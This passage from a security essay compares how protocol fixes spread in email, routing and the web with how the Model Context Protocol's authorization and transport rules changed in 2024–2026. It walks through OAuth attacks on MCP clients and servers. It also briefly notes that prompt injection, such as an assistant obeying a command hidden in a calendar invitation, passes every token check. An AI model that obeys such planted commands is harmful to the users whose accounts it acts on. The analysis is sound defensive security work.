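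But all three providers accept a DMARC policy that requests no action on failing mail, and most domain owners have gone no further. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) found DMARC records on 458,467 of the million most popular domains in July 2026. Of those records, 46.9 percent asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing mail, so about 21 percent of the million domains had such a policy. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, requested no action and gave no address for reports.

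A DMARC policy that takes no action against failing mail is a sensible first step, because a mistake in an organization's own SPF or DKIM settings can make its genuine mail fail. Länge and colleagues therefore recommend starting with reports alone and moving to rejection once the problems are fixed. Of the 19,625 domains in their sample that were at that first stage in April 2025, only about 11 percent had moved to quarantine or rejection by December. Berezin found that the share of DMARC domains with an enforcing policy fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days. Existing domains may not have weakened their policies, since the share also falls when new adopters start with a no-action policy.

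Incentives help explain the delay, because a strict policy mainly protects the people who would otherwise receive forged mail, while the sender risks losing genuine messages. A reader who runs mail servers for his family commented under Berezin's article that Google already tends to file his mail as spam, and that he fears a stricter policy would make this worse.

### Routing on trust

Chan and colleagues base their warning about lock-in on the precedent of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which dates from 1989. Each of the internet's tens of thousands of networks announces to its neighbors which addresses it can reach, and the neighbors pass these claims on. BGP's designers assumed that network operators would be honest and competent. In February 2008, Pakistan Telecom tried to block YouTube inside Pakistan by announcing a false route to it. The announcement leaked abroad, other networks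 accepted it, and much of the world lost access to YouTube for about two hours.

The main fix is the Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI), which the IETF standardized in 2012. It works in three steps:

1. The registries that hand out internet addresses issue certificates to the organizations that hold them.
2. An address holder signs a record naming the network that may announce its addresses.
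3. Other networks download the signed records and compare incoming routes with them. A route may match a record, contradict one or have no record at all.

Signed records do little unless address holders create them and other networks discard the routes that contradict them. For most of the 2010s, few address holders signed and few networks checked. Adoption picked up around 2019 and 2020, when several of the largest international carriers began discarding contradictory routes, which gave address holders a better reason to sign. In May 2024, twelve years after standardization, a monitor run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology showed signed records for just over half of the routes to IPv4 addresses, the older type of internet address.

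The carriers still accept routes that have no record. When nearly half of all routes had none, refusing them would have cut off much of the internet. RPKI also checks only the last network on a route's path, so an attacker can forge a path that ends at the right network. BGPsec, an extension standardized in 2017, has each network sign its own step of the path. It protects a path only if every network along it takes part, so the first networks to install it gain almost nothing, and hardly any have installed it. Thomson and Pauly warn that their advice on keeping protocols changeable is harder to apply to routing, because so many parties take part.

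### The web's late and rapid move to encryption

HTTP's original design did nothing to stop someone between the browser and the site from reading or altering a page. HTTPS sends the same messages over an encrypted connection and makes the site prove its identity with a certificate. The browser company Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, and the IETF published a specification in 2000. *HTTPS by default* (Thompson, Acer and colleagues, 2025) reports that HTTPS still accounted for only 30 to 45 percent of page loads in Google's Chrome browser in 2015, but reached 95 to 99 percent by around 2020.

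During those five years, switching to HTTPS became cheaper and browsers put more pressure on sites to switch. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates in late 2015, when many site owners were still paying for theirs and renewing them by hand. Browser makers withheld some new features from unencrypted pages, and in July 2018 Chrome began labeling every HTTP page "Not secure". Because these changes overlapped, the adoption figures can't show which mattered more.

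Speed was another incentive to adopt encryption. HTTP/2, a faster version of HTTP, came out in 2015. Thaler (2017), in *Planning for Protocol Adoption and Subsequent Transitions*, recounts that HTTP/2's designers considered dropping the unencrypted variant but kept it because they thought removing it could endanger the new version's success. Hardly anyone deployed that variant. The major browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, though the standard didn't require encryption, so site owners who wanted the speed had to encrypt.

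Since about 2020, the HTTPS share has barely risen, and Thompson and colleagues found causes other than lock-in. The largest is private pages, such as the settings page of a home router. These can't easily get a certificate, because an address like 192.168.0.1 refers to different devices on different networks and has no single owner. Leaving out private pages raises the HTTPS share on Linux from 84 to nearly 97 percent. On the public web, many of the remaining sites use HTTP only to redirect visitors to HTTPS, and their owners had never thought about the redirect. A single unencrypted request is still enough to let an attacker send the visitor to a different site.

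In October 2026, Google made Chrome, the most widely used browser, ask every user for permission before opening a public site without HTTPS. According to Help Net Security's *Chrome puts insecure sites behind a permission prompt* (2026), nearly 95 percent of desktop users see no such warning in a given week. Private pages are exempt, and users can still choose to continue, so Chrome still doesn't refuse HTTP outright 26 years after the HTTPS specification.

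### TLS 1.3 in disguise

HTTPS gets its encryption from the Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol, which already had a way to introduce new versions. The client sent the highest version it supported, and the server chose the highest version both supported. Thomson and Pauly call the design sound, but many servers had bugs that nobody had noticed because new versions were so rare. When a client sent a version that one of these servers didn't recognize, the connection failed instead of falling back to an older version. Firewalls and other equipment between client and server caused similar failures.

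The designers of TLS 1.3, which the IETF published in 2018, therefore gave up on the old mechanism and made the new version resemble TLS 1.2:

1. The client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field. It lists the versions it really supports in an extension, a separate part of the message that older servers ignore.
2. A server that understands the extension chooses TLS 1.3, but it also writes the number for TLS 1.2 in the old field of its reply.
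3. Both sides can add leftovers from TLS 1.2, including a message that has no function in the new version. To a firewall, the exchange then looks like two computers resuming an earlier TLS 1.2 session.

The designers also had to prevent downgrade attacks. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 negotiates an older version, it places a fixed marker in the random number it sends to the client. A client that offered TLS 1.3 ends the connection if it finds this marker, because the marker indicates that something has interfered with the negotiation.

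Thomson and Pauly conclude that the mechanisms for changing a protocol stay usable only if people use them. For example, TLS lets a client name the site it is connecting to, and the designers left room for several types of name. The IETF standardized only one, and developers no longer expect to be able to add a second because too much software would mishandle it. As a precaution, clients can include random, meaningless options in their messages, a technique known as grease. A server that mishandles unknown options then fails early, while someone is still around to fix it. Grease has exposed faults in some TLS software, but it can't exercise some mechanisms, including the old TLS version negotiation.

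### How far gatekeepers explain the difference

One hypothesis is that security spreads fastest where a few gatekeepers can refuse the old, insecure behavior. Browser makers can refuse connections, large mailbox providers can refuse messages, and international carriers can refuse routes. They can act as gatekeepers because others lose something when they refuse.

| Protocol | Fix published | Latest adoption figure | What gatekeepers do about the old behavior |
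|---|---|---|---|
| Email | DMARC, 2015 | 46 percent of the top million domains publish a policy and 21 percent enforce one (July 2026) | Large providers require bulk senders to have a policy, but it may be "do nothing" |
| Routing | RPKI, 2012 | Just over half of IPv4 routes have a signed record (May 2024) | Large carriers discard contradictory routes but accept unsigned ones |
| Web | HTTPS, 2000 | 95 to 99 percent of Chrome page loads (around 2020, little change since) | Browser makers withhold features, and Chrome asks permission to open public HTTP sites |

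The web has the highest adoption figure and the most concentrated gatekeepers. But it also took the longest to reach half, at least fifteen years, compared with twelve for RPKI and about ten for DMARC among the 100,000 most popular domains. A few companies made most of the browsers throughout that time, so their power to refuse HTTP can't explain why adoption was slow before 2015 and fast afterward. The percentages also measure different things. A share of page loads gives popular sites more weight, while a share of domains counts every domain equally.

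The evidence better fits a narrower version of the hypothesis, that operators tend to do what gatekeepers require and no more. Few bulk senders can ignore Google and Microsoft, which according to Berezin receive the mail for 38.6 percent of the popular domains that accept mail. The number of DMARC records rose sharply when the large providers required them, but Berezin found no comparable rise in enforcement, which the providers didn't require.

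Gatekeepers also have reasons to demand little. Thaler describes a change in the rules for domain names in non-Latin scripts that made a few names work differently. Browser makers worried that users would blame the browser if a site stopped loading or if they landed on a fraudulent one. Thompson and colleagues write that high HTTPS adoption made it possible to consider stronger measures against the remaining HTTP sites, so Chrome's permission prompt can't have caused most of the web to move to HTTPS. Gatekeepers tend to refuse the old behavior once few people still depend on it, like the operators in the earlier worked example.

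Software makers and operators can make disruptive changes sooner if they act together. Some DNS servers failed when they received a query that used an extension called EDNS, and the software that looks up names had long worked around this by repeating the query without EDNS. In 2019, the makers and operators of that software removed the workaround on an agreed date. Thomson and Pauly say that this took enormous coordination and left a small number of names unreachable for most users. World IPv6 Day in 2011 used the same idea to promote IPv6, the successor to IPv4. Competing websites switched on IPv6 together, so none risked losing customers to the others if something broke.

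Other changes spread without anyone refusing the old behavior. SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote computer over an encrypted connection, succeeded because the people who installed it were also the people it protected. Thaler describes a clearer example, Explicit Congestion Notification (ECN), which lets routers signal congestion without dropping data. Early attempts to use ECN in the 2000s crashed some home routers, and deployment stalled. In the late 2000s, Linux and Windows servers began to accept it by default whenever a client requested it. Support among the million most popular web servers rose from almost nothing in 2008 to 30 percent in 2012 and 65 percent in late 2014. ECN isn't a security feature, and most clients still weren't requesting it, but the case shows that changing a default setting can greatly increase support for a feature.

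Government pressure doesn't guarantee success either. Belgium and Singapore required private companies to support IPv6, and South Korea and Japan offered tax incentives, but Thaler finds that few of these measures had much effect. IPv6 deployment rose significantly only some years after several regional registries had run out of IPv4 addresses.

### Limits of the comparison

The familiar examples of email, routing and the web overrepresent slow repairs, because quick changes attract less attention. For example, the first version of HTTP had no headers or version numbers, and HTTP/1.0 added both without much trouble. Thaler attributes this mainly to the web still having few implementers and users. The familiar examples also leave out protocols that did not survive long enough to be repaired, which makes repair look more likely than it was.

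Agent software should be easier to repair than these older systems. It is younger, its developers update it more often, and much of it relies on a few SDKs, whereas mail servers and network equipment run code from many suppliers and may go years without an update. A few popular hosts could push servers to adopt security measures, as browsers did on the web, and some hosting platforms already enforce OAuth for MCP servers. MCP's breaking revision of July 2026 inconvenienced developers, but by Thomson and Pauly's reasoning it makes their software less likely to fail when the next version arrives.

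The older protocols had an important advantage, though, because engineers knew how to encrypt a connection or sign a record long before most operators did so. No comparable fix exists for prompt injection. Whether security arrives fast enough also depends on how quickly the danger grows. The web's rapid phase took about five years, more than twice as long as MCP has existed, and the models behind agents change much faster than that.

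## What the Model Context Protocol changed between 2024 and 2026

MCP's maintainers have repaired their written standard much faster than engineers did with internet routing. The IETF standardized RPKI 23 years after BGP appeared, while MCP's maintainers added their first authorization rules after four months. By July 2026 they had published five versions of the specification, and each of the last four changed how a client gets permission to use a server.

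| Version | Permission to use a server | Messages and transport |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No authorization framework | Stdio and HTTP+SSE transports, opening handshake |
| March 2025 | Framework based on OAuth 2.1 | Streamable HTTP replaces HTTP+SSE, batching added |
| June 2025 | Tokens tied to a single server | Batching removed |
| November 2025 | CIMD becomes the recommended way to identify a client | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
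| July 2026 | Tighter issuer checks, DCR deprecated | Sessions and handshake removed |

MCP contributor Nate Barbettini says in TechTarget's *Stateless MCP seen as step forward for enterprise AI* that the protocol's early design borrowed heavily from the Language Server Protocol, which connects a code editor to helper programs on the same machine. Developers who wanted to run servers on the web at first had to use HTTP+SSE, which needed two connections, one that stayed open for the server's messages and another for the client's. Streamable HTTP replaced both with a single address.

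### Which attacks the authorization changes stop

In OAuth, a program called the authorization server signs the user in and issues a token. According to WorkOS (2026), the current MCP rules aim for a token that expires quickly and works with only one MCP server. The maintainers arrived at these rules over several revisions.

Before March 2025, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gave developers no common way to restrict access to a remote server. If they left it open, anyone who knew the address could call its tools. The protocol's changelog for that month lists an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. After the user signs in, the authorization server sends the client a one-time code through the user's browser, and the client exchanges the code for a token. The client also creates a secret, sends a hash of it at the start of the login, and reveals the secret only during the exchange, so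 another program that intercepts just the code can't exchange it for a token.

The June 2025 revision dealt with servers that steal tokens. Without it, an attack could go like this:

1. A company's authorization server issues tokens for several MCP servers, among them a calendar and an outside weather service.
2. A user connects an assistant to the weather service, and the client receives a token.
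3. The weather service's operator is malicious and copies the token from the client's request.
4. The operator sends the token to the calendar server, which accepts it because the company's authorization server issued it.

The June revision of the Model Context Protocol classifies MCP servers as OAuth resource servers, which check tokens but can leave login to a separate authorization server. Each MCP server publishes a file that tells clients where to find that authorization server. When clients request a token, they must say which MCP server it is for. A calendar server can then reject a token issued for a weather server, but only if the authorization server writes the intended recipient into the token and the calendar server checks it.

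In November 2025 the maintainers turned to the problem of applications that impersonate other applications. An authorization server needs an application's name and return address. It shows the name to the user when asking them to approve access, and it sends the authorization code to the return address. Under dynamic client registration (DCR), an unknown application supplies both, and the server immediately creates a record for it. An attacker can register under the name of a popular assistant with their own return address. A user who recognizes the name and clicks "allow" then gives the attacker access.

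With a client ID metadata document (CIMD), an application identifies itself by a web address on its developer's domain. The authorization server downloads a file from that address to get the application's name and permitted return addresses. An attacker can still copy the name, but can't put a file on the developer's domain. The proposal that brought CIMD into the Model Context Protocol bases trust on control of the domain instead of prior registration. This probably protects web applications better than desktop ones, because the file doesn't show which program on a laptop is using the address.

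CIMD also does little to protect an authorization server that leaves DCR enabled, because an impostor can still register through DCR.

The November revision also made two smaller changes. Clients can now request permissions in stages, so a thief who steals a token from an assistant that has only read appointments can't use it to delete them. According to Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026), the revision also calls for the user's explicit consent before a client installs or runs a local server. Otherwise, a deceptive link could start a malicious program on the user's machine.

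The July 2026 revision addressed a subtler problem called a mix-up attack, which relies on one client dealing with several authorization servers:

1. An assistant can connect to an honest calendar and a malicious weather service, each with its own authorization server.
2. The user starts to sign in to the weather service, whose authorization server redirects the browser to the calendar's login page.
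3. The user signs in there, and the calendar's authorization server sends a code to the client.
4. The client believes the code came from the weather service, so it sends the code to the malicious authorization server, together with the secret that should have protected it.
5. The attacker exchanges the code for access to the calendar.

Under the new rules, an authorization server should include its own identifier in the response, and the client must check that it matches the one it expected. In the example, the client would see the calendar's identifier instead of the weather service's and stop. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain in their release-candidate announcement that mix-up attacks are a greater danger for MCP because a single client typically connects to many servers.

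However, clients must check the identifier only if it is present, and authorization servers aren't strictly required to send it. If the calendar's authorization server omits it, the client has nothing to compare and the attack can proceed. The maintainers plan to make clients reject responses without the identifier in a future version, and have asked operators to start sending it now. Rejecting those responses immediately would presumably have broken logins at every authorization server that doesn't yet send the identifier.

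The July revision also forbids clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* describes the danger as credential replay. For example, an MCP server might start directing clients to a new authorization server that an attacker controls. A client that reused its old credentials there would give them to the attacker, so it now has to register again.

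None of these rules stops prompt injection. If an assistant obeys a command hidden in a calendar invitation, its requests still pass every check because it has a valid token for the right server.

### Why some features disappeared and others stayed

The maintainers have treated unwanted features very differently. JSON-RPC batching, which let a program send several requests in one message, was the shortest-lived. They added it on March 26, 2025, and removed it in the next revision, on June 18. Developers had no transition period, but few can have come to depend on batching in twelve weeks.

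HTTP+SSE has lasted much longer. Streamable HTTP replaced it on the day batching arrived, but many clients can still use the old transport, and some developers never heard that it was being phased out. A speaker at the MCP Dev Summit (2026) in Bengaluru described spending three days on a server that worked on a laptop but kept failing behind a load balancer, which spreads requests across several machines. It failed because the two connections of HTTP+SSE had to reach the same machine. The speaker hadn't noticed that the maintainers had deprecated the transport two months earlier.

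MCP adopted DCR in 2025, recommended CIMD in its place that November, and deprecated DCR in July 2026. The current authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) keep DCR for compatibility with authorization servers that don't support CIMD. This meets the fourth test for lock-in because the maintainers say openly that they are keeping an old feature for existing software that needs it. The case is mild so far, since a new revision may drop DCR after July 28, 2027. Meanwhile, the maintainers are still repairing it. The July 2026 revision added a field to DCR requests so that authorization servers would stop refusing desktop applications.

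Apart from old software, another reason for delay is that CIMD isn't finished. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026) reached draft 02 at the IETF on July 6, 2026, while MCP's July revision still referred to draft 00. The working draft of the next MCP revision requires draft 03. The operator of an authorization server might reasonably wait until the text settles.

The maintainers removed sessions from MCP without first deprecating them, although sessions had been part of the protocol's ordinary web use. Previously, a client opened with a handshake, received a session ID and attached it to every later request. The session data usually sat on one machine, so the operator had to send all the client's requests there or maintain a shared store. The maintainers laid out their plan in December 2025 and published a release candidate in May 2026, ten weeks before the final version.

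Large operators had strong reasons to support the change. Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* recounts that sessions stopped the company from scaling its own MCP servers, so it founded a working group on transports with Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and other partners. An operator that removes sessions saves money immediately, whatever other operators do. As in the earlier worked example, such a change doesn't need much coordination.

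Sessions were probably in wider use than DCR, yet the new text omits sessions and keeps DCR, so the size of the installed base doesn't explain which features survived. A better explanation may be who has to make the change. MCP clients and servers can negotiate versions, so old software that uses sessions can coexist with new software that doesn't. According to Model Context Protocol's *Versioning*, each request now includes its protocol version, and a server that doesn't support that version replies with a list of those it does. Authorization servers are separate products, often run by a company's identity provider, and take no part in this negotiation. If the new text dropped DCR, an updated client would have no automatic way to register at an authorization server that supports no other registration method.

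### The deprecation policy of 2026

Until 2026 the maintainers had no general rule for retiring a feature. They called HTTP+SSE "deprecated" and two minor options "soft-deprecated", and developers couldn't tell whether the labels meant different things or when either would lead to removal. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (Delimarsky, 2026), or Specification Enhancement Proposal 2596 (SEP-2596), set out a procedure, which the maintainers adopted with the July release.

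In the proposal, Delimarsky, one of MCP's lead maintainers, reports that large implementers at a March 2026 meeting in New York described indefinite support for past versions as "corrosive tech debt". He also quotes one of the project's design principles, which says that removing something from the specification is "nearly impossible". The maintainers therefore expected additions to be close to permanent.

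Both statements need some discounting. The design principle was a warning against adding features carelessly, and the removal of batching had already shown that it wasn't literally true. The implementers were complaining about the cost of maintaining old versions, not describing an insecure convention they couldn't abandon. Even so, people who saw no difficulty in removing features would hardly have needed the policy. It works as follows:

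1. Anyone may propose deprecating a feature on the grounds that another has replaced it, that it carries a risk nobody can fix in place, or that hardly anyone uses it.
2. If the core maintainers approve, the next revision marks the feature as deprecated and explains what to use instead. Any replacement must be ready by then.
3. The main SDKs must mark the feature as deprecated in their code and should display a warning when a program uses it.
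4. The feature stays in the specification for at least twelve months, counted from the release of that revision.
5. The core maintainers may then remove it from a later revision. If they don't, it stays deprecated indefinitely.

The twelve months are meant to cover two six-month release cycles, one for the SDKs to support the replacement and one for everyone else to install it. This is short by the standards of earlier protocols. Delimarsky defends it by arguing that removal is optional, so maintainers can wait if developers aren't ready. This flexibility also weakens the deadline, because developers who expect an extension have less reason to hurry.

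The maintainers can shorten the wait to as little as ninety days when a feature presents an active security risk. This requires a published security advisory or documented attacks, and there must be no way to reduce the danger while keeping the feature. If developers can work around a weakness with extra care, the full year's wait would still apply. Operators can switch off a dangerous feature immediately, without waiting for the specification to change, if they are willing to lose the clients that need it.

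The policy slows ordinary changes to the written standard. The maintainers removed batching after twelve weeks and sessions without any deprecation period, but a similar feature would now remain for at least a year. Delimarsky acknowledges this drawback in the case of batching and leaves open whether experimental features should have a shorter period. The maintainers also wrote in May 2026 that they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. This gives developers more predictability, but mistakes may become harder for the maintainers to discard.

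Warnings won't reach every developer either. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that 81.1 percent of the applications it examined used an official SDK to communicate with servers. The other 18.9 percent had written that part themselves, so no SDK will warn their developers. Delimarsky lists this gap as an open question. He also notes that the project has no shared data on which features people use, so when someone claims that hardly anyone uses a feature, it has to rely on reports from SDK maintainers.

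The maintainers seem to have given two different deadlines for HTTP+SSE. SEP-2596 lets them remove it three months after the policy becomes final, but in their July release announcement they promised a "year-long offramp". In *MCP 2026-07-28*, a migration guide published by the Agentic AI Foundation, Jaiswal (2026) also told developers to expect at least another year.

Under the formal rule, HTTP+SSE becomes eligible for removal three months after the policy is final. Newly deprecated features get twelve months, but the maintainers had already deprecated HTTP+SSE in March 2025, so Delimarsky counted the time since then as the required year and added a short grace period. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the official register, gives the same three-month term. The policy was final by July 28 at the latest, so HTTP+SSE becomes eligible no later than October 28, 2026. Removing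 it still takes a decision and a new revision. The rule allows the maintainers to keep their promise of a year but doesn't require them to.

SDKs could keep supporting HTTP+SSE even if it were removed from the specification, because SEP-2596 lets them support a removed feature for as long as they support an older revision that includes it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features*, the Python SDK still implements everything the July revision deprecated and displays warnings.

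### What the stateless design leaves to developers

Many servers still need information from earlier requests, such as the contents of a customer's shopping basket. Since July, a shop's server gives the client an identifier for the basket, and the model passes it back with the next request. A server that needs an answer from the user in the middle of a task sends the client a question and a description of the unfinished task, and the client returns both with the answer. Any of the operator's machines can then continue the work.

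*The New MCP Specification*, by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri, examines the revision's security consequences. The three work at Akamai, which sells security services, and wrote before the final release. They agree that the revision removes some old dangers. Attackers can no longer impersonate a user by stealing a session number, because session numbers no longer exist. Servers can also no longer interrupt users with questions unrelated to anything the users asked for.

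They object that server developers now have to protect the information that travels through the client. If basket identifiers are numbered in sequence, such as 1001 and 1002, an attacker can guess someone else's. If a server accepts the returned description of an unfinished task without checking it, an attacker can edit the description before sending it back. The specification warns developers to check this information for tampering but doesn't prescribe a method. Clients can also attach labels to their requests, and a carelessly written server might accept a false label that identifies the sender as an administrator.

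An example in the maintainers' announcement of the release candidate illustrates the danger. A server asks the user, "Delete 3 files?", and sends the client a string to return with the answer. The string contains the step number and the names of the three files, in a standard encoding that anyone can reverse, and it has no signature. A server that acted on the returned string without further checks might delete different files from the ones it had asked about. The example is only meant to show the format, but developers often copy examples.

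The maintainers don't appear to have answered Akamai directly. The closest they come to a reply is in the same announcement, where they argue that web services have always used explicit identifiers and that these work better than hidden sessions because the model can see them, reason about them and carry them from one tool to another. This argument is about usefulness and doesn't address guessing or tampering. Making an identifier visible to the model also means an attacker could plant an instruction asking the model for it.

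Akamai's objection is strongest for servers without a login. A server that identifies the caller can check that a basket belongs to that user, so an attacker gains nothing by guessing its identifier. Authorization remains optional in MCP, and a server that doesn't use it has no user to check against, so it must rely on identifiers too long to guess. Akamai is also concerned that an attacker could put different instructions in a message's header and body. The specification partly addresses this by requiring servers to reject messages in which the two disagree.

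Developers also must handle interrupted requests. The old version of Streamable HTTP let a client reconnect and collect missed messages. According to the Model Context Protocol changelog for July 2026, a broken connection now loses the request, and the client must send it again as a new one. If the first request had already booked a flight, the second may book another unless the server recognizes the duplicate. InfoQ's *Stateless MCP Removes Session Affinity Requirements for AWS Server Deployments* (2026) lists this among the concerns that the new design moves from the protocol to other layers of software.

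### Who has moved since July 2026

Companies that run servers were the first to adopt the revision. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that the code-hosting site GitHub updated its server before the official release. GitHub had been writing to a database at the start of each session and reading from it on every request. The revision made both steps unnecessary. Cloudflare and Amazon supported the revision on their hosting platforms, and the Java framework Quarkus had an implementation by September 21.

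The Agentic AI Foundation concludes that developers adopted the revision almost immediately. The foundation oversees MCP, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and most of its examples are companies that sell hosting or helped test the release. It gives no figure for how many servers have switched. Its later article, *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), reports that by August tool calls through OpenAI had reached 98 times their January level, but that growth could come from both old and new versions of the protocol.

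Clients were much further behind. Zuplo's *MCP compatibility matrix* (2026) tracks 22 clients and client libraries, and only two used the July revision when the company last checked every entry, on July 31. One was an official testing tool and the other was the new Python SDK. Eight others specified an older version and twelve specified none. Anthropic's products still used the handshake, although the company had announced on release day that support for the revision was coming. The matrix lists the new TypeScript SDK under the November 2025 version, although the maintainers had announced that all four main SDKs supported the July revision. The SDK may support it without using it by default.

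Zuplo also records whether each client supports particular features:

| Feature | Introduced | Yes | With conditions | No | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP+SSE (deprecated) | November 2024 | 11 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| DCR (deprecated) | 2025 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Naming the intended server when requesting a token | June 2025 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| CIMD | November 2025 | 7 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Checking the authorization server's identifier | July 2026 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 15 |

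These counts are rough. Zuplo sells a gateway for MCP servers, so it benefits if compatibility looks complicated, and "unknown" means that Zuplo found no public statement. Four rows are versions of the official SDKs and five are Anthropic products, so the table is weak evidence of how many people use each feature. But among the three security measures, the older ones have more support, as we would expect if developers adopt new rules steadily but slowly. Three days after a release is too early to tell whether adoption will eventually stop.

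DCR's lead over CIMD matters more because it gives operators of authorization servers a reason to leave DCR on, and as long as it is on, impostors can use it too. Fifteen entries support DCR, the deprecated method, and at most nine support CIMD, its replacement, so a server that refused DCR would turn away several clients unless their users registered them by hand. The earlier worked example shows the same problem on a larger scale, where refusing the old protocol is worthwhile only once few people still need it.

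*MCP Goes Stateless* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex CLI, added support for the July revision in August, but users have to turn it on. The maintainers had warned in their note on the release candidate, reproduced on the release-tracking page *MCP*, that the previous version might remain in use for an "undetermined amount of time".

### Do the breaking changes refute lock-in?

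The July release could be read as disproving the entrenchment objection, because the maintainers removed the handshake even though MCP was already in wide use. They also deprecated three other original features. One of them, sampling, let a server request text from the client's model, and Jaiswal explains that this made it harder to reason about which side should trust the other. If early conventions were as hard to change as the objection predicts, the maintainers should have had to keep at least the most basic ones.

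On the other reading, the maintainers could change the text because other people would do the work of staying compatible. GitHub wrapped the new SDK in extra code so that older clients could still log in. The foundation told server developers that most of them needn't change anything to stay connected, because the main SDKs still supported the old versions. That kept the disruption small, but it also lets software stay on the old version without any immediate penalty. Developers who relied on sessions had more to do. PPC Land's *MCP forces ad tech to rebuild agent servers as sessions disappear* (2026) describes the release as forcing advertising technology companies to rebuild their servers.

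The first reading is right about the specification. It passes the first test for lock-in because the maintainers have dropped or deprecated almost everything they came to see as a mistake, usually within two years. The SDKs also do fairly well on the second test, although some may still default to an older version.

But removing sessions was an unusually easy case, because many of the companies that had to do the work benefited immediately. The identifier check against mix-up attacks is a better test of whether security rules spread, because it gives a client's developer no visible benefit and protects users only when authorization servers cooperate. Zuplo could confirm the check in one of 22 entries.

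Zuplo advises server developers to prefer the July revision but still accept the old handshake. This is sensible given how few clients had moved, but as long as developers follow the advice, their servers will have to support both ways of connecting.

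## Conventions that stayed, and the controls built around them

The July 2026 revision removed sessions and the opening handshake but kept four conventions from MCP's early months. Each leaves others to provide some of the protection. In a specification, "must" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation that developers may set aside for a good reason.

| Convention | Position in July 2026 | Who has to supply the protection |
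|---|---|---|
| Authorization is optional | A server may run without a login | The server's operator |
| The host starts local servers as programs | They have the user's own rights unless someone restricts them | The host's developer or the user |
| The model reads tool descriptions | Descriptions still tell the model what each tool does | The host's developer, and partly the model |
| The host handles user consent | A person "should" be able to refuse a tool call | The host's developer |

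### Optional authorization

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) still describes authorization as "OPTIONAL for MCP implementations". The March 2025 version, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025), introduced that wording, and the November 2025 version repeated it. The rules are strict only for servers that opt in, which must, for example, reject tokens meant for other servers.

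This freedom lets a developer publish a train timetable without running a login system. It becomes risky when the server's purpose changes. The US National Security Agency (NSA) gives an example in its guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026). A developer deploys a simple weather server without restrictions, and someone later uses it to process sensitive data about people at a location. Stronger agents make such a mistake more damaging, because companies connect more powerful tools now that agents can use them, and attackers can use their own agents to search for servers without a login.

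If authorization became mandatory, operators of harmless public servers would have to set up or rent an authorization server, and every client would have to sign in even to read a timetable. Local servers would need an exemption, because under the current text their developers should not follow the OAuth rules and should instead take credentials from the "environment", meaning settings that the program receives when it starts. A narrower rule could require a login only for tools that change something or reveal private data. But the protocol has no reliable way to identify those tools, because each server supplies the labels that describe its own tools' behavior.

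Design judgment explains optional authorization better than compatibility does. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) cites compatibility as the reason for keeping Dynamic Client Registration. It gives no such reason for leaving authorization optional, a choice the maintainers made when MCP was four months old and had few remote servers to protect. Authorization is also optional on the web, where a site can be open to everyone or require a login. Neglect is a better explanation when an individual server holds private data and still has no login.

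### Local servers with the user's rights

The easiest way to try MCP in 2024 was probably to start a local server as a program, using the stdio transport. A developer wrote a short script, a user added an entry to a settings file, and neither needed a web address, a certificate or a login. In November 2025, Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025) still told client developers to support stdio "whenever possible", and stdio remains one of the two standard transports.

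An installed server normally has the same rights as the user. A calendar server needs only the calendar, but the operating system usually also lets it open the user's tax returns. As agents become more useful, people install more of these servers and give them more valuable passwords, so one bad installation can do more damage.

Hosts could restrict local servers by running them in a sandbox, which limits a program to the files and network connections it has permission to use. The message format wouldn't need to change. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) notes that the same messages also work over other channels, and that only starting, stopping and restarting the program depend on the host having launched it. The servers would cause more trouble, because a tool that edits code or searches a user's documents expects broad access to files and would fail in a strict sandbox until someone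 granted it. Windows and Linux also have different sandboxing systems, so the maintainers could hardly require a particular one.

### The dispute over stdio

In April 2026, the security company OX Security reported that this design allowed untrusted configuration to run commands, because the configuration tells a host which programs to start. OX estimated that up to 200,000 instances were exposed. According to OX, Anthropic called the behavior "expected" and declined to change the protocol.

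OX, which sells security products, claims that a behavior of stdio servers allows untrusted configuration to run commands across a large number of systems. OX contacted Anthropic on January 7, 2026, and Anthropic replied that the behavior is an explicit part of how stdio servers work, adding that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". The critical blog post *Ox Security Report*, by flyingpenguin, reproduces the reply.

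The defense is that a local transport exists to start programs. Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* argues that a malicious server can already run any code "by virtue of being run", so the SDK can't protect the user from it through the message channel. It adds that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", and that anyone who wants to run a server with fewer rights has to enforce the limits separately. On this view, an application that accepts configuration from strangers is at fault, just as a code editor would be if it let strangers choose which compiler to run.

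Stdio does help protect a local server from outsiders. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* recommends it for local servers because it limits access to the client that started the program. Other programs on the same machine may be able to reach a local server that communicates over the web. Anthropic may have meant this protection by "secure default", but OX's complaint is about protecting the user's machine from whatever the configuration starts.

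OX's strongest point is that nobody accepts responsibility for that protection. OX also contacted other projects, and flyingpenguin reproduces their replies. The FastMCP project, which makes a library for writing MCP software, replied that starting a program was "by design, per the MCP specification". The LangChain project, which makes a toolkit for building agents, replied that application authors were responsible for checking untrusted input. Each answer is reasonable by itself, but if the protocol's designers leave safety to applications, and application developers copy the behavior because it is in the specification, the same mistake can appear in many products. According to flyingpenguin, more than 32,000 code repositories depend on the affected software.

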